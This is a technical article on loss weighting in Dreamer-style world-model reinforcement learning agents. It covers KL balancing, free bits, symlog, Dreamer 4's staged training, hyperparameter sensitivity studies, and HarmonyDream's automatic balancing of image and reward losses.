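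DreamerV3 may still handle small objects poorly when data are scarce. With about two hours of play per game, it scored 10 on Breakout and −4 on Pong, while IRIS, another agent that learns inside a world model, scored 84 and 15. Both games depend on a small ball, but the two agents differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

### KL balancing

The KL loss trains the predictor to match the encoder and also makes the encoder more predictable. If both effects share a single weight, reducing the pressure on the encoder also reduces how much the predictor's training affects the parameters they share. A poorly trained predictor is also a bad target for the encoder, especially early in training.

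DreamerV2 therefore split the loss in two, a technique called KL balancing:

L_KL = 0.8 · KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ] + 0.2 · KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ]

Multiplied by the overall KL weight, the predictor's and encoder's shares become 0.08 and 0.02 for Atari, or 0.8 and 0.2 for continuous control. DreamerV3 uses 1 and 0.1 for every task, which raises the ratio from 4:1 to 10:1.

Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV2 with and without KL balancing on 55 Atari games. The balanced version did better on 44 games and worse on 6, and the two versions scored within 5% of each other on the remaining 5.

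### Free bits

KL balancing reduces the pressure on the encoder but never removes it. DreamerV3 adds free bits, the max(1, …) in L_dyn and L_rep, so neither loss produces a gradient when the KL divergence is below 1 nat.

In the 20-room example, suppose the agent has passed a sign that hints at which room comes next, and the predictor gives the correct room a probability of 55%. The KL divergence is −ln 0.55, or about 0.6 nats. Both losses raise this to the minimum of 1, so together they add 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to the total loss. Small changes to the network don't change this sum, so both losses have zero gradient, and training at this step depends only on L_pred.

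Without the sign, the divergence is 3 nats, so clipping has no effect. The two weighted losses sum to 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. The predictor receives the full gradient of the divergence, and the encoder receives its own gradient scaled by 0.1.

The encoder can therefore record about 1 nat of unpredictable information per step without penalty, enough to tell apart two or three equally likely outcomes. The drawback is that L_dyn also switches off. In the sign example, the predictor would still predict the wrong room 45% of the time, but L_dyn would no longer train it to improve on that step.

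Hafner and colleagues found in experiments that combining free bits with a small weight on L_rep let them use the same settings for complex scenes and simple games. The example of the ball and the leaves suggests a limit to this result, because a weak penalty helps preserve information about the leaves as well as the ball.

### Uniform mixing

In earlier experiments, the KL losses sometimes spiked. This can happen because KL divergence has no upper limit. If the encoder assigns probability 1 to a value and the predictor assigns it a probability of one in a billion, that variable alone contributes 20.7 nats, and the resulting gradient can be much larger than the other gradients.

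DreamerV3 prevents this by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the outputs of both the encoder and the predictor. In the default model, which has 200 million parameters, each variable has 64 possible values. No value can then have a probability below 0.01/64, or 1 in 6,400, so one variable can contribute at most about 8.8 nats.

### Symlog and two-hot targets

The sizes of the other losses depend on the units of the data. Some observations are not images but lists of numbers, such as joint velocities or item counts, and these can be very large. Rewards may be around 1 in one game and in the thousands in another. Under a squared error, large values produce large gradients, so a weight of 1 would have a different effect in every environment.

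For numerical observations, DreamerV3 uses the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones. It turns 0.1 into 0.095 and 1,000 into 6.9. If the network predicts 0 and the true value is 1,000, half the squared error falls from 500,000 to about 24. The decoder predicts the compressed value, and the inverse function, symexp, converts it back when needed. Smaller reconstruction gradients also make the balance between reconstruction and L_rep more stable.

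Rewards and returns are often partly random, so DreamerV3 predicts a distribution over fixed values, called bins, instead of a single number. The bins run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), with wider gaps between the larger values. Each target is a two-hot vector, which divides a weight of 1 between the two nearest bins. For example, if two neighbouring bins are at 1.72 and 6.39, a reward of 3 gives a weight of 0.73 to the lower bin and 0.27 to the upper one, because 0.73 × 1.72 + 0.27 × 6.39 ≈ 3.

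The network learns these weights with a classification loss. The gradient for each bin's output is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so it lies between −1 and 1 whether the reward is 3 or 3,000. The output weights of the reward head and critic also start at zero, because large random reward predictions had delayed learning in some runs.

*Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) reports that classification also significantly improved the results of a different agent that learns inside a world model. The agent used it to predict rewards and returns, and the experiments covered Atari, simulated robots and the survival game Craftax.

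These techniques limit how much the scale of the data affects the losses, but they don't make the losses equal.

### Which gradients shape the representation

Hafner and colleagues tested how much DreamerV3 relies on reward and value signals and how much on reconstruction, using 14 varied tasks. In one version of the agent, they stopped the reward and value gradients from changing the representation. In another, they stopped the reconstruction gradients. The output heads whose gradients were stopped still learned from the representation but could no longer change it.

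Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Reward and value gradients improved it further on only some tasks. The researchers conclude that Dreamer "rests predominantly on the unsupervised objective of its world model", unlike earlier agents that often learned only from task signals. They published per-task results as learning curves, not scores.

DreamerV2's version of this experiment has numerical results for 55 Atari games. The table's median and mean use the same scale as EfficientZero's scores, with a human player at 1. The record column gives the average score as a fraction of the human world record, counting anything above the record as 1. The last column compares each version with the full agent.

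| Version | Median | Mean | Record | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamerV2 | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 | – |
| Reward gradients stopped | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image gradients stopped | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Without image gradients, the agent played little better than at random in most games. Without reward gradients, the median and record scores barely changed. The mean score fell by almost half, but it is dominated by a few games with very high scores. The agent improved on 15 games without reward gradients, and Hafner and colleagues suggest this is because a representation that isn't fitted to past rewards may work better in new situations.

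The experiment shows only that Dreamer as designed needs reconstruction. Each version removed just one part of the agent, so the version without image gradients still had the KL loss, which pushes the encoder to discard detail, and little besides reward prediction to oppose it. MuZero, which has no such KL loss, did well on Atari without reconstruction. Reward gradients may have had little effect because reward adds little that the images don't already provide, or because the reward loss is too small next to the image loss to have much influence.

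### Dreamer 4: training in stages

If Dreamer's representation depends mainly on reconstruction, most of the world model can learn before any reward is available. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which was built this way. It learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game during training. The goal was to mine a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

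Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent sequence model with a 1.6-billion-parameter transformer, and the encoder and decoder with a separate 400-million-parameter tokenizer. Hafner and colleagues describe three training phases, but the first takes up two rows in the table because the tokenizer trains before the transformer.

| Phase | Losses | What they update | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokenizer | Reconstruction | Tokenizer | – |
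| 1. World model | Video prediction | Transformer | Tokenizer |
| 2. Agent finetuning | Video prediction, imitation, reward prediction | Transformer, policy head and reward head | Tokenizer |
| 3. Imagination training | Policy and value losses | Policy head and value head | Tokenizer, transformer and reward head |

In phase 1, the tokenizer learns to reconstruct video frames, some of them with random patches hidden. Its loss is the squared pixel error plus 0.2 times a perceptual loss called LPIPS. The tokenizer then stays frozen while the transformer learns to predict its representations. The transformer's loss therefore can't remove information from these representations to make them easier to predict, so Dreamer 4 doesn't need L_rep. The size of the representation limits its detail instead, since it has 8,192 numbers for a frame of 691,200.

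To train the transformer, Dreamer 4 adds noise to each representation and penalises errors in recovering the clean version. The weight on this loss depends on the signal level τ, which is 0 for pure noise and 1 for a clean representation:

w(τ) = 0.9τ + 0.1

When the input is almost pure noise, the best prediction is close to the average of the dataset, so there is little to learn and the weight is low. Adding this weighting reduced the Fréchet Video Distance from 151 to 102, where the distance measures how far generated videos are from real ones. The weights can therefore matter even within a single prediction loss.

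In phase 2, the policy head learns to imitate the human players and the reward head learns to predict rewards, each for the current step and the next eight. Training on the video prediction loss continues so that the model keeps what it learned in phase 1. All three losses update the transformer, so this is the phase where prediction and control can conflict.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions to keep the world model accurate. First, they restricted the use of agent tokens, which are extra inputs that tell the transformer which task to perform. The policy and reward heads make their predictions from these tokens. Agent tokens can draw on information from the other tokens, but the other tokens cannot draw on information from them, so the task can affect the predicted video only through the agent's actions. Without this restriction, the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear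 whenever the task is to mine one. The restriction does not block gradients, so the control losses can still change the shared parameters.

The second precaution is to train the two losses on different data. Half the training sequences are selected at random, and the other half all show a player completing one of the tasks. The imitation loss uses only the successful sequences. The video loss uses only the random ones, because a world model trained on too many successes would generate overly optimistic trajectories.

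To balance the losses, Dreamer 4 divides each one by a running estimate of its root mean square, a measure of its typical size. If one loss is usually about 200 and another about 0.5, both come out near 1. This removes most of the need to set weights by hand, but losses of equal size don't necessarily have equal gradients. A loss can stay large because its target is partly random, even when the network has little left to learn from it.

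In phase 3, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories. Its loss uses only whether each return was above or below the value head's estimate, so the scale of the rewards has no effect. A KL term with a weight of 0.3 keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the phase 2 policy. Since the transformer is frozen, none of these losses can damage the world model. Hafner and colleagues report that updating the whole transformer gave small additional benefits but took more computation. It also required them to keep applying the video and reward losses and the KL term so that those parts of the model continued to work.

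They tested the agents on 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each and recorded how often each agent obtained three of the items on the way to a diamond and beyond the first tools:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation from Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 after phase 2 | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
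| Dreamer 4 after phase 3 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Imitation worked much better starting from the world model than from scratch, and somewhat better than starting from Gemma 3. Part of the advantage over training from scratch may come from extra data, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while the agent trained from scratch learned only from sequences that completed a task. Imagination training then raised the iron pickaxe success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and produced the only diamonds, in 7 of 1,000 episodes. None of these comparisons removes the video loss from phase 2, so they don't show how much the agent gained from training on prediction and control together.

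## How sensitive Dreamer-style agents are to their settings

Dreamer's loss weights, like its learning rate and network size, are hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before training. An agent is sensitive to its hyperparameters if it performs well only when someone tunes them for each new task.

### Measuring sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity as the gap between two average scores. One is the average when each environment gets its own best setting. The other is the highest average that a single setting reaches across all environments. Suppose there are two tasks and two possible settings:

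| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A everywhere | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting B everywhere | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Best setting for each task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Tuning for each task gives 0.85 and either single setting gives 0.60, so the sensitivity is 0.25. In general it is

Φ = (1/N) Σ_e max_h Γ(e, h) − max_h (1/N) Σ_e Γ(e, h)

where N is the number of environments and Γ(e, h) is the score of setting h in environment e.

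Scores from different environments need a common scale before they are averaged. In experiments by Adkins and colleagues, good returns on a running task were orders of magnitude larger than those on a swimming task. They rescaled each environment's scores so that the 5th percentile of all observed results became 0 and the 95th became 1. For example, if those percentiles are 100 and 1,100, a result of 600 becomes 0.5.

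The gap is only useful alongside the tuned score, because a poor agent that scores 0.1 with every setting has a gap of zero. The gap also depends on which settings and environments the researchers include. In the example, adding a setting C that scores 0.7 on both tasks would reduce it to 0.15. Keeping only A and B but adding an easy third task on which both score 1 would reduce it to 0.17, although the agent would be just as hard to tune for the first two tasks.

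The gap also doesn't show how many hyperparameters need tuning, so Adkins and colleagues find the smallest number that must be tuned for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For a single hyperparameter, a plot of performance against its value is often enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls an algorithm insensitive if this curve is fairly flat over a wide range of values, and highly sensitive if performance changes a lot over a narrow range. If the best result is at the edge of the tested range, the best value may lie outside it.

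### From a search to a single configuration

For each new task, Hafner and colleagues recommended tuning DreamerV2 by trying KL weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, two discount factors, and four values of the entropy weight, which controls how strongly the actor's loss encourages varied actions. Training DreamerV2 on one Atari game took almost 10 days with one GPU, so trying all 32 combinations once would take about 320 GPU-days.

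"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models", the DreamerV2 paper, used some settings outside the range it recommends for tuning. For a simulated humanoid that learned to walk from images, it used a KL weight of 2, which is 20 times the Atari value, and an entropy weight a hundredth of the Atari value. These values were chosen to speed up learning, so the humanoid might also have learned to walk with others, but more slowly. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a lower discount factor than the default improved the score.

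Hafner and colleagues designed DreamerV3 to remove the need for this search. They used one configuration on more than 150 tasks, and it matched or beat most of the agents that other researchers had designed and tuned for particular benchmarks. This comparison is demanding, but it doesn't measure sensitivity. DreamerV3's average score with one configuration corresponds to the second term of the formula for Φ. Computing the first term would require tuning DreamerV3 separately for every task, which might improve its scores a little or a lot.

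DreamerV3's results in Minecraft are some evidence that its default settings work on a new task without tuning. Each training run took about nine days on one GPU, which made extensive tuning difficult, so the researchers used the defaults. All 10 DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. None of the comparison agents found any, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate and entropy weight of two of them for this game. Still, by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

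DreamerV3's "one configuration" does not include model size or replay ratio, which varied between benchmarks. The model had 12 million parameters for robot control and 200 million for the other benchmarks. Hafner and colleagues report that the smaller model did equally well on robot control. The replay ratio, which is the number of stored steps the agent trains on for each new step it takes, ranged from 32 on Atari to 1,024 on a set of small diagnostic tasks, and was chosen to fit each benchmark's data budget. In tests on two environments, performance rose steadily with both model size and replay ratio, so choosing them mostly means deciding how much computation to use. Loss weights are harder to choose because setting them too high or too low can do harm.

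### Which techniques mattered

Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's robustness techniques one at a time and retrained the agent on 14 varied tasks. Every technique helped on average. The KL objective, which includes KL balancing and free bits, mattered most, followed by return normalisation and then the two-hot classification loss for rewards and returns. Each technique was critical on some tasks but often made no difference on others.

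Return normalisation balances the return against the entropy bonus for varied actions in the actor's loss. If one game's rewards are 100 times as large as another's, the same entropy weight has a hundredth of the relative influence, and the agent may stop exploring too early. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. With a range of 500, a return of 250 becomes 0.5. This allows a fixed entropy weight of 0.0003, whereas DreamerV2's instructions called for searching for a suitable weight.

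DreamerV3 never divides returns by less than 1, so small returns stay as they are. Suppose rewards are so rare that the returns differ by only 0.01, mostly because of errors in the critic. Dividing by 0.01 would make these errors 100 times as large, and they could outweigh the entropy bonus when the agent most needs to explore.

Most of the techniques are needed on at least one of the 14 tasks, so average scores are a poor guide to whether a particular task needs a given technique. A designer who tested DreamerV3 on only two or three tasks might remove a technique as useless and then find that the agent fails on another task.

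The ablation does not show whether the techniques reduce the need for tuning or make the agent better. Suppose removing a technique lowers the average score under fixed settings from 0.8 to 0.6. If tuning the weaker agent for each task restores the score to 0.8, the technique was a substitute for tuning. If the score stays at 0.6 even after tuning, the technique improved the agent in a way that tuning could not. Telling these cases apart would require tuning the agent on every task, both with and without the technique. The wide range of KL weights in DreamerV2 suggests that the KL techniques at least partly replaced tuning.

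### Published loss weights

The table lists the main weights in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. For DreamerV2, the two KL columns show the overall KL weight multiplied by the 0.8 and 0.2 shares from KL balancing, assuming the humanoid agent used the same shares. For DreamerV3, they show the weights on L_dyn and L_rep.

| Agent | Reconstruction | KL, training the predictor | KL, training the encoder | Entropy |
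|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, Atari | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| DreamerV2, continuous control | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| DreamerV2, humanoid | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 settings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| DreamerV3, later settings | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) lists the 2023 settings and uses them to study how DreamerV3 performs under changes such as stronger gravity. The weight on L_dyn later doubled from 0.5 to 1. The learning rates, the optimiser and the method of limiting large gradients also changed, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the doubling.

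DreamerV3's weight for training the encoder is 0.1, between DreamerV2's values for Atari and continuous control. But the same weight has a different effect in the two agents, because DreamerV3 uses free bits, which switch off both KL losses when the divergence is below 1 nat.

Weights are even harder to compare between agents that compute their losses differently. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Suppose the squared error averages 0.01 per number, the reward loss is 0.5, and both losses have a weight of 1. Summing the errors gives an image loss of about 123, which is 99.6% of the total loss, while averaging them gives 0.01, which is 2%. The averaged version would need an image weight of 12,288 to match the summed one.

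KL losses have the same problem to a lesser degree. DreamerV2's representation has 32 variables, so summing their divergences gives a value 32 times as large as averaging them.

A reward weight of 1 also has a different effect in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 because they use different types of reward loss. DreamerV2 compresses rewards to between −1 and 1 and uses half the squared error, so its reward loss varies by at most 2 if the prediction stays in that range. DreamerV3 uses a classification loss, which has no such limit.

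Some agents replace reconstruction with a loss that has a much smaller range. The main prediction loss in *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) is the negative cosine similarity between predicted and actual features of the next image. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and always lies between −1 and 1, so with a weight of 1 this loss can change the total by at most 2 per prediction. A summed image loss can change it by hundreds, so the cosine loss may need a very large weight to have a similar influence.

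Multiplying every loss weight by 10 usually changes little, because common optimisers such as Adam divide gradients by a running estimate of their typical size, which mostly cancels a shared factor. The ratios between the weights matter much more, but they are only meaningful alongside the loss formulas. Measuring the gradient that each loss sends to the shared encoder would be a better way to compare the losses.

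### Dreamer's techniques in another agent

If DreamerV3's techniques make tuning easier in general, they should also help other agents. Researchers have tested several of them in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns a policy and a value function without a world model.

Sullivan and colleagues (2023) applied techniques from DreamerV3 to PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. According to Adkins and colleagues, the paper found that symlog, which compresses large numbers, was especially helpful on Atari when rewards were not clipped. Clipping, a common practice, cuts off rewards above or below fixed limits. This already removes most differences in the size of rewards, so symlog has less to compress.

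Sullivan and colleagues did not tune PPO separately for each version they tested. Adkins and colleagues found that tuning can change which version performs best. They tried five values for each of four PPO hyperparameters (the learning rates of the actor and critic, the entropy weight and a setting for estimating returns), which gave 625 combinations. They ran each combination 200 times on five simulated robot tasks, leaving out those that often made training diverge.

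None of the normalisation techniques in the study both improved the tuned score and reduced sensitivity. Dividing the actor's learning signal by a percentile range, as DreamerV3 does, improved the tuned score but increased sensitivity by even more. Applying symlog to the value targets lowered the score and may have slightly increased sensitivity. Normalising observations may have reduced sensitivity a little, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

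The percentile results partly support DreamerV3's rule of never dividing by less than 1. The versions with and without this limit were similarly sensitive overall, but the version with it scored higher when the researchers tuned only a few hyperparameters for each task. That advantage could matter more than overall sensitivity to a user who has time to tune only one or two settings.

The symlog results don't necessarily contradict those of Sullivan and colleagues. Adkins and colleagues suggest that rewards on their five tasks may not have varied enough for symlog to be useful. Atari scores vary much more between games. Together, the two studies suggest that symlog helps mainly when the problem is a very wide range of rewards, and doesn't make PPO easier to tune in general.

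Neither study tests how to balance prediction against control. PPO has no decoder or dynamics predictor, so it cannot use KL balancing and free bits, the most important group of techniques in DreamerV3's ablation.

### Changing the world model's settings

In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) tested the settings of a DreamerV3-style world model for a quadrotor drone that had to fly past obstacles to a target using depth images. They trained models on four sets of simulated rooms: one with a single fixed layout, one with five fixed layouts, and two in which the obstacles' positions varied continuously.

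The settings were changed a few at a time, and the best result was kept before the next few were changed. The reported figure for each setting is the difference between the highest and lowest evaluation loss, as a percentage of the highest. For example, if the losses ranged from 8 to 10, the figure would be 20%.

| What changed | Values | Effect on evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Network sizes | 256, 512, 1,024 | About 20% |
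| Length of training sequences | 16, 32, 64 steps | About 35% |
| Type and size of the representation | Continuous, or categorical with size 32 or 64 | About 35–50% |
| Random seed | Five seeds | Under 5% |

The study did not vary the loss weights, including β, which balances reconstruction against the KL loss in the world model's loss. The results therefore show that network size, sequence length and the representation affect prediction, but they don't show how sensitive the model is to the balance between its losses.

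A setting can have a large effect in this table but a small sensitivity gap. Sequence length changed the loss by about 35%, but 64 steps was best in all four sets of rooms, so a designer could use it everywhere without losing anything. The largest networks were also best in all four sets. The best representation size was 64 for the two sets with fixed layouts and 32 for the two with varying obstacles, so this setting might need some tuning. The best network size and sequence length were the largest tested, so even larger values might have worked better.

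Zanatta and colleagues conclude that the world model's quality depends far more on design and training choices than on the environment, and that the same configuration can be reused. This conclusion applies only to prediction, because they trained policies only with the best model for each set of rooms and so didn't test how much each setting affected flying.

The training rooms affected how well the policies flew in unfamiliar rooms. The policy trained on a single layout reached the target in 99.5% of simulated flights in that layout, but in only 54.5% of flights in rooms with 10 randomly placed obstacles. A policy trained with obstacles spread evenly over many positions succeeded in 72.0% of flights in those same rooms. A configuration that predicts well in every set of rooms can therefore still produce policies that differ greatly in how well they transfer.

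Hauri and Zenke removed whole losses, which is equivalent to setting their weights to zero, and measured how well the agent then played. They used Crafter, a simpler game modelled on Minecraft, whose score gives extra credit for new achievements. They also tested a version with the reward gradient stopped.

| Version of Dreamer-CDP | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 16.2% ± 2.1 |
| Reward gradient stopped | 12.7% ± 1.6 |
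| Without L_dyn and L_rep | 6.3% ± 1.9 |
| Without feature prediction | 3.2% ± 1.2 |

The agent depended heavily on its feature prediction loss and its KL losses, and less on the reward gradient. These results compare only full weight with zero, so they don't show whether halving or doubling a weight would have mattered. An agent could fail without a loss and still work over a wide range of weights for it.

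The comparison with DreamerV3 also depends on the measure. Dreamer-CDP's Crafter score was slightly higher than DreamerV3's published 14.5%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its total reward was lower, at 9.8 against 11.7. A designer might choose different weights depending on which measure they tune for.

Measuring sensitivity across a full benchmark takes a lot of computation. Hafner and colleagues estimated that testing one change to DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games with five seeds would take more than 60,000 GPU-hours, or about seven years on one GPU. The PPO study by Adkins and colleagues, with more than 4.3 million runs, took the equivalent of about four and a half years on one GPU. Testing all four recommended KL weights for DreamerV2 on the same games would take more than 27 years on one GPU, and testing other settings would add to that.

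## HarmonyDream: raising the weight of reward against image prediction

Dreamer gives the image reconstruction and reward prediction losses a weight of 1 each, although the image loss is usually far larger because it sums errors over thousands of pixel values. Ma and colleagues tested raising the weight of the reward loss, then built HarmonyDream, which adjusts the weights automatically during training.

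### How large the imbalance is

In the earlier example, a 64 by 64 colour image with 12,288 values had an image loss of about 123 when the average squared error was 0.01. A reward prediction that is off by 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, so the image loss is almost 500 times as large. Yet the reward error is serious if the reward is always 0 or 1, while the image error may mean only a slightly blurred picture if pixel values span a range of 1.

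In DreamerV2, Ma and colleagues measured an image loss about 100 times larger than the reward loss. DreamerV3's techniques narrow this gap but don't close it. Symlog compresses large values, but the gap comes mostly from the number of values in an image. DreamerV3's classification loss for rewards is larger than DreamerV2's squared error, but on RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with detailed images, the image loss was still about 100 times larger than the reward loss.

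The gap between the reward loss and the image loss is only a reason to suspect a problem, because a small loss can still have a large gradient. Changing the weight on the reward loss tests whether there is one.

### Training with a larger reward weight

Ma and colleagues trained DreamerV2 on three Meta-World tasks in which a robot arm has to pull a lever up, pull a handle sideways or hammer in a screw. They tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 and left the image weight at 1. Raising the reward weight made the agents learn considerably faster. The best weight was 100 for the lever and 10 for the handle, even though both tasks use the same robot arm.

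An agent that succeeds earlier also collects better data, which could explain some of the faster learning. The HarmonyDream paper removes this effect by training agents on a fixed dataset of 250,000 steps that a separate DreamerV2 agent had recorded over its whole training, from low returns to high ones.

HarmonyDream then examines a trajectory in which the agent with a reward weight of 1 failed to lift the lever. The world model received the first 15 frames and predicted the next 35 from the actions alone. It predicted that the lever would move with the arm and that this would earn reward, although the real lever had not moved. A policy trained inside such a model can earn imagined reward just by moving the arm. With a reward weight of 100, the model predicted the outcome correctly.

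Ma and colleagues call the error a spurious correlation. A lever that wrongly follows the arm changes few pixels, so it adds little to the image loss, and at a reward weight of 1 the wrong reward prediction also adds little to the total loss. They chose this trajectory because the default agent had failed on it, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common the error is.

A second test covered all three tasks. The researchers collected 20,000 trajectory segments of 50 steps each, half from agents with the default weight and half from agents with the better weight (100 for the lever and 10 for the other two tasks). They trained a small network to predict the true positions of the important objects from each world model's representation. The network's error was lower for world models trained with the larger reward weights, so their representations held more accurate information about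 the objects.

Ma and colleagues also removed the image loss from DreamerV2. The agents did worse, and their results varied widely between runs, even with a larger weight on the reward loss. A further offline test compared two models, both with a reward weight of 100. Each model received 35 frames and then predicted the rewards for the next 15 steps. The mean squared error was 0.379 with the image loss and 0.416 without it, so learning to predict images reduced the error by about 9%.

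### How this fits with Dreamer's reliance on reconstruction

When Hafner and colleagues stopped Dreamer's reward gradients, its scores often changed little. The results with larger reward weights suggest that this was at least partly because reward has little influence at its default weight. Both groups found that Dreamer does badly without the image loss.

In the earlier example, a larger reward weight can lead the encoder to keep the ball and drop the leaves, which no setting of the KL loss weight did.

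Now suppose that one of the eight places where the ball can land earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. A model that records nothing about where the ball landed does best by predicting a reward of 1/8, and half its squared error averages 0.055. Recording whether the ball landed in the scoring place removes this error and lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.063, but adds 0.38 nats to the KL divergence.

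| Detail the encoder could record | KL cost at β = 1 | Loss avoided with reward weight 1 | Loss avoided with reward weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the ball scored | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Exact place of the ball | 2.08 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Arrangement of the leaves | 2.08 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a reward weight of 1, encoding any detail adds more to the total loss than it removes, so the encoder drops them all. With a weight of 10, it records whether the ball scored but still drops the leaves and the ball's exact position, which could matter for the next bounce. Predicting reward preserves only the details that the current reward depends on, which is one reason to keep a substantial image loss.

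### Deriving the automatic weights

Trying weights of 1, 10 and 100 on every new task takes a lot of computation, and the best weight may change during training. One simple alternative is to divide each loss by its own current value. But each value comes from a small batch of data, so one unusual batch would change the weights abruptly. HarmonyDream instead learns a number σ for each loss, and this number changes smoothly. Its first version replaces each loss L with

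L/σ + log σ

The weight on the loss is 1/σ. The first term on its own would push σ towards infinity, which would make the weighted loss vanish, and the log term penalises this. To find the best σ, set the derivative of the expected value to zero:

−E[L]/σ² + 1/σ = 0

This gives σ = E[L], the average loss. The weight is then 1/E[L], and every weighted loss averages 1. For a fixed loss L, substituting σ = L into the formula gives 1 + log L. Training therefore approximately minimises the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so halving the reward loss lowers that sum as much as halving the image loss, whatever their sizes.

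The trouble comes when a loss gets very small. As the model learns to predict reward well, E[L] approaches zero and the weight grows without limit. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the reward weight became so large that the dynamics loss diverged and the agent's performance fell. Ma and colleagues therefore changed the log term:

L/σ + log(1 + σ)

Setting the derivative to zero now gives

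−E[L]/σ² + 1/(1 + σ) = 0

which rearranges to σ² − E[L]σ − E[L] = 0, with the positive solution

σ = (E[L] + √(E[L]² + 4E[L])) / 2

For E[L] = 0.01, the square root is √0.0401, or about 0.200, so σ is about 0.105 and the weight is about 9.5. The first version would give a weight of 100. For very small losses, the new weight is close to 1/√E[L], which grows much more slowly than 1/E[L]. Large losses get almost the same weight in both versions:

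| Average loss | Weight, first version | Weighted loss | Weight, rectified version | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| 123 | 0.0081 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0.99 |

The rectified version changes the image loss from 123 to 0.99 and the reward loss from 0.25 to 0.39. The image loss is then about 2.5 times the reward loss, instead of almost 500 times.

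HarmonyDream applies the rule to the image reconstruction, reward prediction and KL losses. For DreamerV3, which splits the KL loss in two, Ma and colleagues recombine the parts in a fixed ratio and learn one weight for both. The method adds only one learned number per loss and has no settings of its own to tune.

An older method called uncertainty weighting uses a similar formula but counts the image differently. It estimates a noise level for each pixel value, so the image term has 12,288 log terms instead of one:

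L_o/σ_o + 12,288 log σ_o

The minimum is at σ_o = L_o/12,288. An image loss of 123 therefore gives σ_o = 0.01 and a weight of 100. The weighted image loss is then 12,288, compared with 1 for the reward loss. Uncertainty weighting makes each pixel value count as much as the reward, so the image as a whole still dominates. In tests on three robot tasks, uncertainty weighting and two other methods for balancing several losses did worse than HarmonyDream.

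Like the normalisation in Dreamer 4, HarmonyDream balances only the sizes of the losses, so a partly random target can distort the weights. If a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability and nothing in the image reveals which, the best prediction is 5, and the loss (half the squared error) stays at 12.5 however long the model trains. The rectified rule then lowers the reward weight to about 0.07, which also weakens training on any part of the reward the model could still learn. Ma and colleagues say that future work should find better measures of each task's contribution than the size of its loss.

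### Results and limits

HarmonyDream raised success rates or returns on robot tasks with images by 10 to 69 percentage points over the original agent. The table shows results from several benchmarks. DMC Remastered modifies the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), a standard set of simulated robot tasks, by randomly changing the floor, background, lighting, camera position and robot colour in every episode.

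| Benchmark | Original agent | Result with HarmonyDream |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | DreamerV2 | Over 75% success on pushing and over 90% on assembly, where the original learned no useful policy |
| RLBench | DreamerV2 | 28 points more success on pushing a button and 50 on reaching a target |
| DMC Remastered | DreamerV2 | Much better learning on three tasks |
| Atari 100K | DreamerV3 | Mean human-normalised score up from 108% to 136.5%, median from 42% to 67.1% |
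| Standard DMC | DreamerV2 | Little change, except on the four-legged running task |
| Crafter | DreamerV3 | Marginal gain |

The gains are largest where small objects decide the outcome or where much of the image is irrelevant. Standard DMC and Crafter have clean images with prominent objects, so the image loss already leads the model to represent what matters. Ma and colleagues saw no harm from the method on these benchmarks.

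Automatic weights also did better than hand-tuned ones on most of the Meta-World and DMC Remastered tasks. With the KL weight fixed at 1 and only the image and reward weights adapting, the agent did slightly worse than when all the weights adapted, but still clearly better than DreamerV2, so most of the benefit seems to come from balancing images against rewards.

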